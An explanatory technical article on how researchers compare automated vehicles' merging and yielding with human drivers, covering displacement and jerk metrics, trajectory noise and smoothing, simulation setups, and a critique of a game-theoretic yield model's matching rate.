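# Measuring whether automated vehicles decide like human drivers in interactive traffic

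## What is compared when a vehicle is said to decide like a human

An automated driving system steers, accelerates and brakes a vehicle without a human driver. In traffic, it also has to settle with other road users who goes first, for instance when a vehicle merges from a ramp, cuts into a queue or turns across oncoming traffic. Developers and researchers often make the case for such a system by showing that it handles these situations as human drivers do. They measure how far its behaviour departs from recordings, also called logs, of real road users' positions and speeds over time.

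Researchers want automated vehicles to decide like human drivers partly because other people have to anticipate what the vehicles will do. According to Markkula, Madigan and colleagues (2020), in *Defining interactions*, an overly cautious automated vehicle can cause congestion and frustration, and one that moves unexpectedly can cause crashes. Other drivers also have to accept the vehicle. Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, include in that acceptance legibility, which is how easily others can tell what the vehicle is about to do. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Like Decision-Making of Autonomous Vehicles in Dynamic Traffic Scenarios*, likewise cite public demand for socially acceptable driving. Researchers also want simulated cars to behave like human drivers because developers test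 their systems in simulated traffic. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, criticize popular simulators for moving the surrounding cars by simple rules or by replaying recordings, so that the test traffic does not react as people would.

### Interactive scenarios, and one merge

Markkula and colleagues define an interaction as a situation in which two road users each appear to adjust to the prospect that both want the same piece of road at the same moment. A pedestrian waiting for a car whose driver neither slows down nor visibly pays attention does not count, because only the pedestrian has adjusted. A review, *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (2022), excludes two drivers on different arms of a junction with traffic lights, because the lights settle the order and the drivers usually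 do not influence each other. The dataset paper *InterHub* (2024) uses the same definition to identify interactions in recorded traffic. A traffic situation that meets this definition is called an interactive scenario.

Suppose a vehicle on a ramp is 60 m from the merge point and travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h), while a vehicle on the main road is 100 m from the same point and travels at 25 m/s (90 km/h). If both keep their speed, the ramp vehicle arrives after 60/20 = 3.0 s and the main-road vehicle after 100/25 = 4.0 s. The ramp vehicle's lead time is the difference, 1.0 s.

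Some researchers use this difference to decide whether there is a conflict. In *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026), two vehicles are in conflict only if their arrival times at the shared space differ by no more than a preset limit. The merge above counts as a conflict with a limit of 2 s but not with a limit of 0.5 s, so the choice of limit affects which human behaviour enters a comparison.

With a lead of one second, the slower ramp vehicle reaches the merge point when the main-road vehicle is 25 m behind, measured from front bumper to front bumper, and closing at 5 m/s. If each vehicle is 4.5 m long and nobody reacts, they touch about 4 s later. If the main-road vehicle instead starts 80 m from the merge point at 20 m/s, the lead time is still 1.0 s, but the gap never closes. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, had nine pairs of people drive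 a simplified merge against each other and found that distance and speed influence the outcome separately. A driver with a larger projected lead in metres was more likely to merge first, but at an equal projected lead, the faster driver was less likely to. They therefore advise against reducing the starting situation to a single arrival-time figure, and a lead time is best read together with the two speeds.

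### Decision, timing and motion

The ramp driver's decision is whether to go, entering ahead of the other vehicle, or yield, letting it pass first. The timing of the decision is the moment the driver commits to it, and the motion is what the vehicle then does. The same decision to go can produce different motions. The driver might accelerate at 2 m/s² straight away and reach the merge point after about 2.6 s at slightly over 25 m/s, or might hold 20 m/s and count on the other driver to slow down. In *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021) use the human-factors terms for this distinction and call the choice of manoeuvre tactical behaviour and the way the driver executes it operational behaviour.

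Three quantities describe the vehicle's motion along the road. Speed is the rate of change of position, acceleration is the rate of change of speed, and jerk is the rate of change of acceleration, measured in metres per second cubed. If a driver presses the accelerator and acceleration rises steadily from zero to 2 m/s² in half a second, the jerk is 4 m/s³, which passengers feel as a tug.

A recording shows only motion, so researchers have to infer the decision, and they can get it wrong even in ordinary cases. Suppose the ramp vehicle slows from 20 to 18 m/s over one second and then holds that speed. A researcher who labels decisions by braking would record "yield", while one who labels them by order of arrival would record "go", because the ramp vehicle still reaches the merge point after about 3.3 s, ahead of the other vehicle's 4.0 s. The driver may have started to yield and then changed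 their mind, or may only have slowed for the bend. Markkula and colleagues make the general point that a third-party observer has no access to either road user's intentions, so even judging that the two are in conflict is an interpretation.

It is even harder to tell from a recording when a driver made a decision. In Siebinga and colleagues' simulator experiment, both drivers could watch the two vehicles for a while before their pedals worked. Many accelerated or braked the instant they gained control, and in most of the trials without a collision, one driver's first input was to speed up and the other's was to slow down. They had evidently settled who would go first before the vehicles' movement could show it. An analysis based only on the vehicles' tracks would date those decisions too late, at the first pedal input. After that input, drivers tended to hold a constant acceleration until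 something made them decide again, so a sudden change in acceleration is probably the best sign of a decision in a recording.

The same limit applies to any system fitted to recordings. Rahmani and colleagues note that a model can follow the recorded paths closely without reproducing the mental processes behind them, such as inattention or misjudgement.

### Where the recordings come from

Some recordings come from cameras on drones, helicopters or tall buildings. Siebinga and colleagues prefer this kind of data for validating models because the drivers do not know they are being observed, and people who know may drive differently. However, the footage yields only positions. Researchers calculate speed from successive positions, acceleration from successive speeds and jerk from successive accelerations, and each step magnifies the error. At ten frames per second, a 5 cm error in one position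 shifts the calculated speed by 0.5 m/s and the calculated acceleration by as much as 10 m/s², which is more than most cars achieve in an emergency stop. Researchers smooth the tracks to remove such spikes, so a human jerk profile is partly a product of the smoothing.

Other recordings come from sensors on a moving vehicle. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes the nuPlan dataset, for which cars with cameras and laser scanners recorded 1,282 hours of driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Software turned the sensor readings into tracks of the surrounding road users. The dataset leaves out night and heavy rain because they would have degraded the tracks. The operators drove the cars manually and were told to drive naturally and safely. Karnchanachari and colleagues report that most comparable datasets mix manual and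 automated driving. Unless the manual stretches in those datasets are separated out, researchers who compare an automated vehicle with the sensor vehicle's path may be comparing it with another automated system.

### Open loop, closed loop and log replay

In open-loop evaluation, the system proposes an action at each moment, and researchers compare it with what the human driver did in the recording. The vehicle follows its recorded path whatever the system proposes, so each proposal starts from where the human driver actually was, and errors cannot build up. In closed-loop evaluation, the system's actions take effect, in simulation or on the road, and change what happens next. If the system brakes a little late on the ramp, it must make its next decision with a smaller gap.

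Closed-loop simulation needs other road users, and the easiest way to supply them is log replay, in which they repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested vehicle does. Suppose that in the recorded merge the ramp driver yielded and the main-road driver held 25 m/s. If the tested vehicle instead merges ahead at a steady 20 m/s, the replayed vehicle stays at 25 m/s and hits it from behind about 4 s after the merge point. A real driver would very probably have slowed. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, conclude that replayed vehicles make real drivers look far more aggressive than they are.

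The usual substitute is to have the other vehicles follow a rule. In nuPlan's reactive mode, they start from their recorded positions and then follow the Intelligent Driver Model, which sets each vehicle's acceleration from its speed, its distance to the vehicle ahead, and how fast it is closing that distance. Montali and colleagues find agents of this type too accommodating. A tested system that pushes in may therefore crash under log replay but avoid a crash when the other vehicles follow the rule, and neither result is much evidence of how people would have responded.

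What is compared also often depends on whether the evaluation is open loop or closed loop. In open loop, nuPlan scores only how close the proposed path and heading are to the human driver's. In closed loop, it scores at-fault collisions, staying on the drivable road, progress, time to collision, compliance with speed limits, and comfort. Natural human driving helped to set some of the thresholds, but a high closed-loop score indicates good driving rather than similarity to the human driver.

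### Planners, driver models and sim agents

Researchers compare three different things with human drivers, and they often use the same metrics for all of them.

The planner is the part of an automated driving system that chooses the vehicle's manoeuvre and path. The original nuPlan proposal (Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues, 2021) includes a group of metrics called human driving similarity, which measure errors in speed and position and compare acceleration and jerk with human levels. At crosswalks and unprotected turns, they also check whether the planner and the human made the same decision. Displacement error is the distance between the generated and recorded positions at the same moment. Caesar and colleagues point out that it penalises a planner for merging a little earlier or later than the recorded driver, even though both choices may be equally good. A large displacement error is therefore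 not necessarily a fault in the planner.

A driver model is a model of human driving. Some planners contain one to predict how others will respond, for example whether the main-road driver will slow down if the ramp vehicle goes. Here a displacement error is a prediction error. If the model places the main-road vehicle 10 m further back than it turns out to be, the planner enters a gap of 15 m that it had calculated as 25 m. Driver models can also stand in for recordings. *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior* (Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov, 2026) describes them as behaviour references, benchmarks against which to compare an automated vehicle. The robotaxi operator Waymo has made a model of this general sort, a virtual driver called ReD, to help its vehicles avoid accidents, according to *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis* (Dent, June 2026).

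A sim agent is a simulated road user for a planner to interact with, and it should behave like a real one. Montali and colleagues require sim agents to match the full distribution of human behaviour. Over a hundred simulated runs of the same merge, the ramp vehicle should go rather than yield about as often as human drivers do, so a single run that differs from the recording of the real merge is not an error.

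The target collision rate depends on which meaning of "decides like a human" is intended. For a planner the target is zero, but specialists disagree about sim agents. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) want agents to crash as little as possible, because unintended crashes make test results harder to interpret. Montali and colleagues warn that a collision rate cannot measure realism, since agents that never move never collide. The two positions fit different uses. Dependable traffic is needed for a clean test of one planner, but to estimate how often a planner will meet trouble, the simulated traffic has to make the same kinds of mistakes as human drivers, at the same rate.

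Mohammad and colleagues had two general-purpose language models from 2025, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, drive both vehicles in the simplified merge that Siebinga and colleagues had used with people. The human pairs collided in 28 of 990 trials, or 2.8%. The o3 model had no collisions in 110 trials, where the human rate would give about three, and it left an average gap of 9.3 m at the merge point, compared with 3.9 m for people. These results are good for a planner but too cautious for a model of human driving. Gemini 2.5 Pro left almost exactly the human gap and changed speed by nearly the human amount, but it collided in 28 of its 110 trials. The average gap excludes collisions, so its close match to the human gap is based only on the other 82 trials.

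### Three claims that a similarity figure may have to support

The most modest claim is that the vehicle's behaviour resembles human behaviour in the respect measured and in the situations sampled. A sound comparison is enough to establish this. The claim does not extend to other respects, so a planner that accelerates like a human driver may still go when a human driver would yield.

Calling a driver model valid means claiming that it is good enough for a stated use. Siebinga and colleagues (2021) argue that developers should set the largest acceptable difference from human behaviour separately for each controller, for example by checking that the controller still interacts safely when its predictions are wrong by that amount. The size of the difference alone does not show whether a model is valid. A model that misjudges arrival times by half a second might be good enough for a planner that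 merges only with a lead of 3 s, but useless to one that accepts 1.0 s. A model that is valid for prediction may also be unfit for simulating traffic, where the spread of behaviour matters as well as the most likely response.

The safety claim is that the system causes acceptably few and acceptably mild collisions on the roads where it will drive. Supporting it requires evidence about collisions and the situations that lead to them, both of which are rare in recordings of everyday traffic. In practice, the three claims are not always true together. A perfect copy of human drivers would crash as often as they do.

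## Comparing motion: position error, acceleration profiles and jerk profiles

Most comparisons with a recording start from position, because the recording contains positions. Researchers measure how far the system's path lies from the human driver's. Many then compare acceleration and jerk to see how each vehicle sped up and slowed down.

### Displacement error and root mean square error

Let e₁, e₂, … eₙ be the displacement errors at n successive moments. Three summaries of them are in common use:

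- Average displacement error = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n
- Final displacement error = eₙ
- Root mean square error = √[(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n]

The final error depends only on the last moment, so a vehicle that leaves its lane and returns by then has a final error of zero. The root mean square error gives extra weight to large misses because it squares each distance before averaging. Researchers also apply it to speed, acceleration and jerk, using the difference between the two values instead of a distance.

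In the merge described earlier, the ramp vehicle starts 60 m from the merge point at 20 m/s, and the main-road vehicle starts 100 m away at 25 m/s. Suppose the recorded ramp driver went first, holding 20 m/s, and a planner in the same position yields by braking at 3 m/s². If the main-road vehicle holds its speed, yielding is a sound decision, because the planner reaches the merge point after about 4.6 s, when the other vehicle's rear bumper is 9.5 m past it. But after one, two and three seconds, the planner is 1.5, 6 and 13.5 m behind the recorded position. These give an average error of 7.0 m, a final error of 13.5 m and a root mean square error of 8.6 m.

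A second planner brakes at 1.5 m/s², which puts it exactly halfway between going and yielding. All three of its errors are half the first planner's (3.5 m on average, 6.75 m at the end and 4.3 m root mean square), but its path is dangerous. It reaches the merge point after about 3.4 s at just under 15 m/s. The main-road vehicle is then 9.4 m behind its rear bumper and closing at about 10 m/s, so the two collide within a second unless someone reacts.

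Fixed limits on position error do not solve the problem. In its open-loop test, nuPlan (2023) compares positions once a second over the next 3, 5 and 8 s and sets a limit of 8 m on both the average and the final error. At the 3 s horizon, only the yielding planner exceeds the limit on final error; the halfway planner stays within it. A separate rule counts a proposal as a miss if it strays more than 6 m from the recording within 3 s. Both planners break that rule, so it does not distinguish the safe path from the dangerous one.

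A model trained to minimise squared error also tends towards the halfway path. Suppose half of all drivers go in this situation and half yield. A model that always predicts "go" has a mean squared error of zero for the drivers who go and 73.5 m² for those who yield, or about 37 m² overall. A model that always predicts the halfway path has a lower error, about 18 m² for every driver, even though nobody drove that path. The two models have the same average displacement error, 3.5 m, so that measure does not favour a real manoeuvre either.

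Benchmarks for predicting other road users often let a model offer several paths and score only the closest. This avoids rewarding a model for averaging the possible paths, but Caesar and colleagues point out that a planner usually has to produce a single path. In closed-loop tests, nuPlan displays the displacement error but leaves it out of the score. Experiments are needed to determine whether planners with a low displacement error drive well.

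### Comparing acceleration and jerk over time

A profile is the curve of a quantity, such as acceleration, against time. The simplest way to compare two profiles is to draw them on the same axes. An overlay shows at a glance whether the system braked earlier or harder than the human driver. However, it does not quantify the difference, and the reader sees only the encounters the researchers chose to plot.

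The choice of numerical method can change which system ranks as the most human. Suppose a human driver holds a steady speed for one second, brakes at 2 m/s² for one second, then holds the new speed for two more. The table compares this driver with three systems. The first brakes in the same way but a second later, the second never brakes, and the third starts braking when the human does but brakes half as hard for twice as long, so it loses the same amount of speed.

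| Comparison with the human profile | Same braking, one second late | No braking | Half as hard, twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-by-point root mean square error (m/s²) | 1.41 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Average error after alignment in time (m/s²) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence (0 to 1) | 0 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| Wasserstein distance (m/s²) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A point-by-point comparison makes the system that never brakes look more human than the one that brakes correctly but late, because it penalises the late system twice, first for not braking when the human driver did and then for braking after the human driver had stopped braking. The method compares only the values at each instant and ignores the shape of the manoeuvre.

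Dynamic time warping, the usual method for aligning curves in time, allows for such delays. It pairs every point on one curve with at least one point on the other, moving forward through both from start to finish. Of all such pairings, it keeps the one with the smallest total difference. Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, used it on vehicles braking to a stop behind another vehicle. They compared 38 stops by driverless taxis, which they had filmed from a helicopter in Phoenix, with 775 stops in Waymo's public dataset. They jointly aligned the gap to the vehicle ahead, the difference in speed and the following vehicle's own speed, dividing each by its standard deviation so that metres and metres per second could be added.

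Zhang and colleagues chose this method because a frame-by-frame comparison would confuse differences in behaviour with differences in reaction time. They note that a constant delay does not change their measure, but in a merge a delay can be the most important difference. A ramp driver who has a one-second lead and hesitates for a second may have lost the chance to go, yet the aligned acceleration curves would match perfectly. Including the gap to the vehicle ahead in the comparison helps, because a driver who brakes late ends up closer to that vehicle. Researchers can also limit how far the algorithm may shift the curves, as Zhang and colleagues did for lane changes by allowing only two frames in either direction.

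The Jensen-Shannon and Wasserstein measures ignore the order of events. Researchers sort all the acceleration values from each side into a histogram and compare the two histograms. If p and q are the two sides' shares of values in a given bin, and m is their average, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is half the sum of p·log₂(p/m) over all bins plus half the sum of q·log₂(q/m). It is 0 for identical histograms and 1 for histograms that do not overlap. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average shift needed to turn one side's values into the other's, and it has the same unit as the values.

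The Jensen-Shannon divergence does not account for how far apart the bins are. If a human driver always brakes at 2 m/s², a system that always brakes at 2.5 m/s² and one that always brakes at 6 m/s² both get the worst possible value of 1, provided the bins are narrow. Their Wasserstein distances are 0.5 and 4 m/s². The gentle braking in the table has a worse divergence than no braking for the same reason. The human driver never braked at 1 m/s² but spent three seconds at zero. The Wasserstein distance, however, is not very sensitive to rare events. Braking at 8 instead of 2 m/s² for 1% of the time adds only 0.06 m/s² to the distance, although those moments may be the ones that matter for safety.

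Neither measure takes the circumstances into account. A system could brake and accelerate in different situations from people and still match the human histogram. Pooling data from different situations can also hide differences, as the Waymo dataset shows. Zhang and colleagues compared the time between successive vehicles setting off at a green light. For human drivers following human drivers, they found no significant difference between Waymo's data and the Phoenix recordings using a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. But these intervals usually get shorter further back in the queue. When the researchers compared each place in the queue with measurements published by Lin and Thomas in 2005, the Waymo intervals were longer at every place, for example 2.89 s against 2.31 s for the second vehicle. The two comparisons used different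 reference data, so their results do not strictly contradict each other, but the pooled test alone would have suggested that Waymo's data on human behaviour were sound.

Whichever measure researchers use, they need to know how much human drivers differ from each other. A distance of 0.5 m/s² between a system and one driver means little if two human drivers typically differ by 0.8 m/s². Zhang and colleagues made this kind of check by comparing the distances between the two datasets with the distances within Waymo's data. The distances between datasets were larger by 0.22 on average on their standardised scale (p < 0.0001). That p-value overstates the evidence, because the test treated 29,450 pairs as independent when they involved only 38 Phoenix stops. The same comparison would work for a planner, whose distance from human drivers should be no larger than their distance from one another.

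These comparisons usually cover one vehicle at a time, although an interaction involves two. *Measuring Similarity of Interactive Driving Behaviors Using Matrix Profile* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) compares whole encounters, using the speed and two position coordinates of each vehicle. The method cuts these six series into short windows and searches the other encounter for the closest match to each window. The distance between two encounters is the share of windows without a close enough match. In one example, 242 of 261 windows had a match, giving a distance of about 0.07. The method keeps the relation between the two vehicles within a window, but it does not require the windows to match in the same order. It also rescales each window by its own mean and spread, so hard and gentle braking with the same shape can look alike.

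### How measurement noise changes the profile

Small position errors grow when researchers use positions to calculate acceleration and jerk. To calculate acceleration, researchers take three successive positions, add the first and third, subtract twice the second, and divide by the square of the time between frames, Δt. If each position has an independent random error with standard deviation σ, the acceleration error has a standard deviation of √6·σ/Δt², which follows from the derivation in *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data* (Thiemann, Treiber and Kesting, 2008). Jerk requires four positions, and the same reasoning gives an error of √20·σ/Δt³.

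At 25 frames a second, Δt is 0.04 s, and a position error of 1 cm produces an acceleration error of about 15 m/s² and a jerk error of about 700 m/s³. By comparison, the firm press on the accelerator described earlier produced a jerk of 4 m/s³. The errors increase with the frame rate, so at ten frames a second the same 1 cm produces smaller errors of about 2.4 m/s² and 45 m/s³.

Real tracking errors cause less distortion than these figures suggest, because they are correlated from frame to frame. If the software places a vehicle 30 cm too far forward in one frame, it will probably make a similar error in the next, and a constant offset cancels when one position is subtracted from the other. But errors that change slowly are harder to notice. Coifman and Li (2022), in *A New Method for Validating and Generating Vehicle Trajectories*, checked the reported track of one truck against the original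 video and found errors ranging from −1.2 to +7.3 m over about 80 m of road. They point out that the usual plausibility checks cannot detect an error if the resulting spacing or acceleration looks reasonable.

That truck comes from NGSIM, a US government collection of traffic recordings from the 2000s that is widely used to study driver behaviour. Its first dataset caps accelerations at ±3 m/s², and Thiemann and colleagues found that two thirds of the values were at the cap. One example driver appeared to switch between hard braking and hard acceleration several times a second. In the later recordings from the I-80 and US-101 motorways, about 10% of accelerations were beyond ±3 m/s². *Using Empirical Trajectory Data to Design Connected Autonomous Vehicle Controllers* (2020) gives a similar figure, over 11%, for 15 minutes of the US-101 recordings. *The highD Dataset* (2018), which introduces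 drone recordings of German motorways, rules out the raw NGSIM tracks for analysis because they contain collisions that never happened and impossible speeds and accelerations.

The shape of the human profile can depend on how strongly researchers smooth such data. Thiemann and colleagues replaced each value with a weighted average of its neighbours, with weights that fall exponentially with distance in time. They set the filter width to 0.5 s for positions, 1 s for speeds and 4 s for accelerations. They chose 4 s because the spread of accelerations fell quickly as they widened the filter, then levelled off at about that width, which suggested that most of the noise had gone. A 4 s filter is very wide for a merge. If a driver brakes at 2 m/s² for one second, the smoothed curve peaks at only about 0.25 m/s². A planner that braked exactly like this driver would therefore seem to brake about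 eight times as hard when compared with the smoothed recording.

Newer datasets from automated vehicles' sensors have the same problem, mainly with jerk. In *Large Car-following Data Based on Lyft level-5 Open Dataset*, Li, Jiao and colleagues (2023) tested recordings from Lyft's automated cars against three plausibility rules. Acceleration should lie between −8 and 5 m/s², jerk should lie within ±15 m/s³, and jerk should not change sign more than once in a second. Almost all the raw accelerations passed, but 34% of the data for automated cars and 25% for human-driven cars broke the rule on sign changes. For Waymo's data, they quote 86% breaking this rule when jerk is calculated from positions and 37% when it is calculated from the speeds supplied with the dataset. After filtering, the share in the Lyft data fell to about 0.45%. Li and colleagues set part of the filter by trial and error,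 guided by the plausible range of acceleration, so the cleaned curves partly reflect their expectations of how people drive.

Some datasets are already smooth when researchers download them. According to Zhang and colleagues, Waymo's software estimates each position from both earlier and later frames, which suppresses both abrupt braking and delays in setting off. They found fewer sharp decelerations and short headways in Waymo's data than in their own 2023 recordings from Phoenix. Smoothing may not be the only reason, because Waymo's data were recorded before 2021, in several cities and with older driving software.

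They also tried to remove the effect of noise in their own recordings by adding artificial errors of increasing size, measuring how the distance between the datasets changed, and extrapolating back to zero error. This works only if the estimate of the original error is right. Their estimate may be too low for speed, because they derived it from average speeds over stretches that often lasted more than 40 s, and errors in momentary speed are usually larger.

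These problems affect planners and human drivers unequally. A planner's simulated path contains no tracking noise, while the human path comes from camera footage processed by tracking software and a filter. Too little smoothing makes the human driver seem jerky, while too much makes the planner seem jerky by comparison. A fairer comparison would sample the planner's positions at the same rate, add similar errors and apply the same filter, then repeat the calculation with other filter widths to see whether the conclusion holds. Researchers need the same care when they use acceleration and jerk to label human decisions as going or yielding.

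### Jerk as a measure of comfort and as a measure of resemblance

Lower jerk generally makes a ride more comfortable. But to resemble a human driver, a system must have jerk close to the human value, so one that is much smoother than people is a poor match. Many studies calculate the same curves to assess both comfort and human-likeness, so readers can easily mistake a result about comfort for evidence of human-likeness.

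In *Toward a Holistic Multi-Criteria Trajectory Evaluation Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Naidja, Font and colleagues (2025) compared a left turn generated by their planner with 11 human turns recorded at a junction without traffic lights in Versailles. They plotted the paths and jerk profiles together and used the human turn with the least jerk as the reference. The planner's jerk was consistently lower, which they presented as smoother and more comfortable driving.

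The planner's consistently lower jerk is evidence of comfort, but it is also evidence that the planner turns differently from the recorded human drivers. The lower jerk is unsurprising, because the planner's objective penalised jerk beyond ±0.9 m/s³. Part of the difference may also be noise, since the human jerk had to be calculated from recorded motion. Naidja and colleagues also used the smoothest turn as the reference, which represents only one end of the range of human behaviour.

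One person drove all 11 turns, under instructions to stay in the middle of the lane, so the sample could not support a general claim about human drivers. Naidja and colleagues selected the turns from a larger set to represent cautious, balanced and assertive driving, and they state that the sample is not meant for statistical inference. They tested interaction separately, in a case where their vehicle stopped for about 3.65 s to let a human-driven car through. The outcome was safe, but they did not compare the decision to stop with what human drivers do in the same situation.

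In the 2021 proposal for nuPlan, Caesar and colleagues listed limits on jerk, acceleration and steering rate under vehicle dynamics, separately from the metrics for similarity to human driving. In the 2023 documentation, jerk affects the closed-loop score only through a pass-or-fail comfort test. To pass, a planner must keep jerk along the road within 4.13 m/s³ and total jerk, including the sideways part, within 8.37 m/s³, and meet limits on acceleration and turning. These limits come from recorded expert driving, but a planner with almost no jerk passes just as easily as one with typical human jerk. The Autoware Foundation, which develops open-source driving software, uses the same jerk limits in its own evaluation tools.

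Elayan and Kontar (2026), in *Learning the Pareto Space of Multi-Objective Autonomous Driving*, use a much stricter limit, classifying motion as jerky if its jerk exceeds 2.5 m/s³. After smoothing recordings of automated vehicles in Washington, D.C., they found that about 75% of the vehicles exceeded this limit at some point. A vehicle counts even if it exceeded the limit for only a tenth of a second, so the percentage rises with the length of the recording and with any noise left after smoothing. They give no figure for the human drivers in the same traffic, who may have exceeded the limit just as often.

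The choice of jerk limit can affect a planner's decisions as well as the smoothness of the ride. A jerk of 4 m/s³, as in the firm press on the accelerator, is just within nuPlan's limit, above Elayan and Kontar's, and more than four times the 0.9 m/s³ that Naidja and colleagues allow. A planner that kept to 0.9 m/s³ would need 2.2 s to reach an acceleration of 2 m/s², instead of 0.5 s at 4 m/s³, in a merge where it has only about 3 s before the merge point. The smoother planner might therefore have to yield where a human driver would go.

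## Matching yield-or-go decisions against labels taken from recordings

Some researchers compare decisions instead of motion. They label each moment of a recording as yielding or going, give their model the same traffic situation, and calculate the matching rate, which is the share of moments where the model's decision equals the label. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, report a matching rate of 81.73% on recordings of German motorways, which they interpret as high consistency with human decisions.

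### A merge as a game between two vehicles

Huang and colleagues treat a merge as a game, in which each player's result depends on what both players do. One player is the ramp vehicle and the other is a vehicle on the main road. At each moment, each vehicle either yields or does not, and a reward function scores the result. The main-road vehicle's reward is:

λ₁ × (predicted gap to the ramp vehicle ÷ own speed) ÷ reference time + λ₂ × (speed it can reach ÷ reference speed)

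The first part rewards safety and the second rewards progress. The ramp vehicle's reward combines its time gap to the vehicle or end of the ramp ahead with its distance to the main-road vehicle.

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ express how much a driver cares about safety and progress, respectively. Suppose yielding would add 0.3 to the safety part and subtract 0.2 from the progress part. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, yielding is worth 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.20, so the driver should yield. With the weights reversed, yielding is worth −0.10, so the driver should go.

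To predict the gap, the model starts from each vehicle's current speed and acceleration. It raises the acceleration if the vehicle goes, lowers it if the vehicle yields, and projects the motion a short time ahead. It then solves for an equilibrium, a pair of probabilities at which neither vehicle could raise its expected reward by changing only its own behaviour.

In the published equations, however, each vehicle's choice hardly depends on what the other chooses. Each vehicle's motion adds a separate term to the predicted gap, so the main-road vehicle gains the same amount by yielding whether the ramp vehicle yields or goes. The model accounts for the other vehicle's position and speed but leaves out the reasoning "I can go because the other driver will probably yield", which game theory is usually used to capture.

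An equilibrium of such a game also gives every action a probability of 0 or 1, except in an exact tie. Huang and colleagues report intermediate probabilities, which may come from an exponential rule they mention. Under that rule, a gain of 0.20 from yielding gives a yield probability of 1 / (1 + e^−0.20), or about 55%.

### Learning the weights from human drivers

Huang and colleagues estimate the weights by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain what people did. Many rewards usually fit the same behaviour, so the maximum entropy version selects the least certain probability distribution that reproduces the average features of human behaviour. The features here are the gap and speed terms in the rewards.

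The calculation starts with a guess at the weights and solves the game. It then compares the average features under the resulting probabilities with the features of the labelled human behaviour, adjusts the weights in proportion to the difference, and repeats until the difference is small.

They run this calculation separately for every moment of every merge. Each moment has two labels, one per vehicle, and the model has four weights to reproduce them, so close agreement at this stage is weak evidence. An earlier paper on driving games, *Generalized dynamic cognitive hierarchy models for strategic driving behavior* (2021), reports that a combination of two simple driver models could account for every decision in its dataset. It nevertheless concludes that matching everyday driving is not enough to judge a planner, and tests planners in specific critical scenarios.

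Merges not used in training provide a more informative test. Huang and colleagues trained a Bayesian network, a model of how uncertain quantities depend on one another, on 65,198 moments from 1,550 merges. The network estimates the weights from the distance and speed difference between the two vehicles, the room ahead of the ramp vehicle, and the ramp vehicle's speed. For 188 other merges, the game turns the network's weights into a probability for each action, and the more probable action counts as the model's decision.

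Plotting the probabilities against time gives a curve for each vehicle. Huang and colleagues show several of these curves next to the labels, including one for a ramp driver who changed lanes ahead of the main-road vehicle, and find that the curves and labels are very similar. A curve shows when the model switches from one decision to the other and how much probability it assigns to each, but the matching rate shows neither. A model that switches half a second late in every 2.5 s encounter matches 80% of the moments. A model that is right throughout four such encounters and wrong throughout the fifth also matches 80%, although its mistakes are much more serious.

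### How the labelling rule works, and where it fails

The human labels come from the acceleration and jerk along the road:

- If acceleration is negative, the label is "yield".
- If acceleration and jerk are both positive, the label is "non-yield".
- If acceleration is positive but jerk is not, the label is "yield".

This rule mislabels an ordinary way of going first. Suppose the ramp driver from the earlier example, who is 60 m from the merge point at 20 m/s, raises the acceleration to 2 m/s² over half a second, then eases off the accelerator over the next two seconds. The vehicle speeds up throughout those 2.5 s and reaches the merge point after about 2.8 s, more than a second ahead of the main-road vehicle. But jerk is positive only during the first half-second, so the rule labels the remaining two seconds "yield". Over the 2.5 s, a model that correctly decides to go at every moment matches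 20% of the labels, and one that always yields matches 80%.

The rule also mislabels drivers who brake for reasons other than yielding. If a main-road driver slows down for a lorry ahead, the rule labels the decision "yield", even if the driver has not noticed the ramp vehicle. This error affects the weights because the main-road vehicle's reward has no term for the vehicle ahead, so the fitting procedure can attribute the braking only to caution towards the ramp vehicle.

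A driver may also go first by holding a steady speed, such as 20 m/s, and letting the other driver adjust. The true acceleration is then zero, which the rule does not cover, so small measurement errors determine the label. Jerk is especially sensitive to these errors, as the previous section explained. If measured acceleration and jerk were each positive half the time and independent of each other, the rule would label 75% of the moments "yield".

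Researchers could check the labels against the outcome of each merge. Huang and colleagues end an encounter when a separate model puts the ramp vehicle's probability of changing lanes above 50%, provided that no main-road vehicle has overtaken it. In most of these encounters, the ramp driver probably went first. If a large share of those drivers were labeled "yield", that would suggest the labels do not describe who gave way.

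### Which moments produce the matching rate

Huang and colleagues report the following results. The two rows marked "by subtraction" follow from their figures.

| Test data | Sequences | Matching points | Matching rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All motorway recordings | 188 | 9,467 of 11,583 | 81.73% |
| highD recordings only | 38 | 1,925 of 2,316 | 83.12% |
| exiD recordings only (by subtraction) | 150 | 7,542 of 9,267 | 81.4% |
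| Sequences with changing interaction | 145 | 6,913 of 8,964 | 77.12% |
| Other sequences (by subtraction) | 43 | 2,554 of 2,619 | 97.5% |
| Test cars, all sequences | 25 | Not given | 72.73% |
| Test cars, changing interaction | 13 | Not given | 69.84% |

The 43 sequences without changing interaction raise the overall rate by more than four percentage points. They are easy to match, probably because the driver does much the same thing throughout. If half the points had come from such sequences, the same model would have scored about 87%. The 77.12% rate on the other sequences is a better summary of how the model handles the situations it was designed for.

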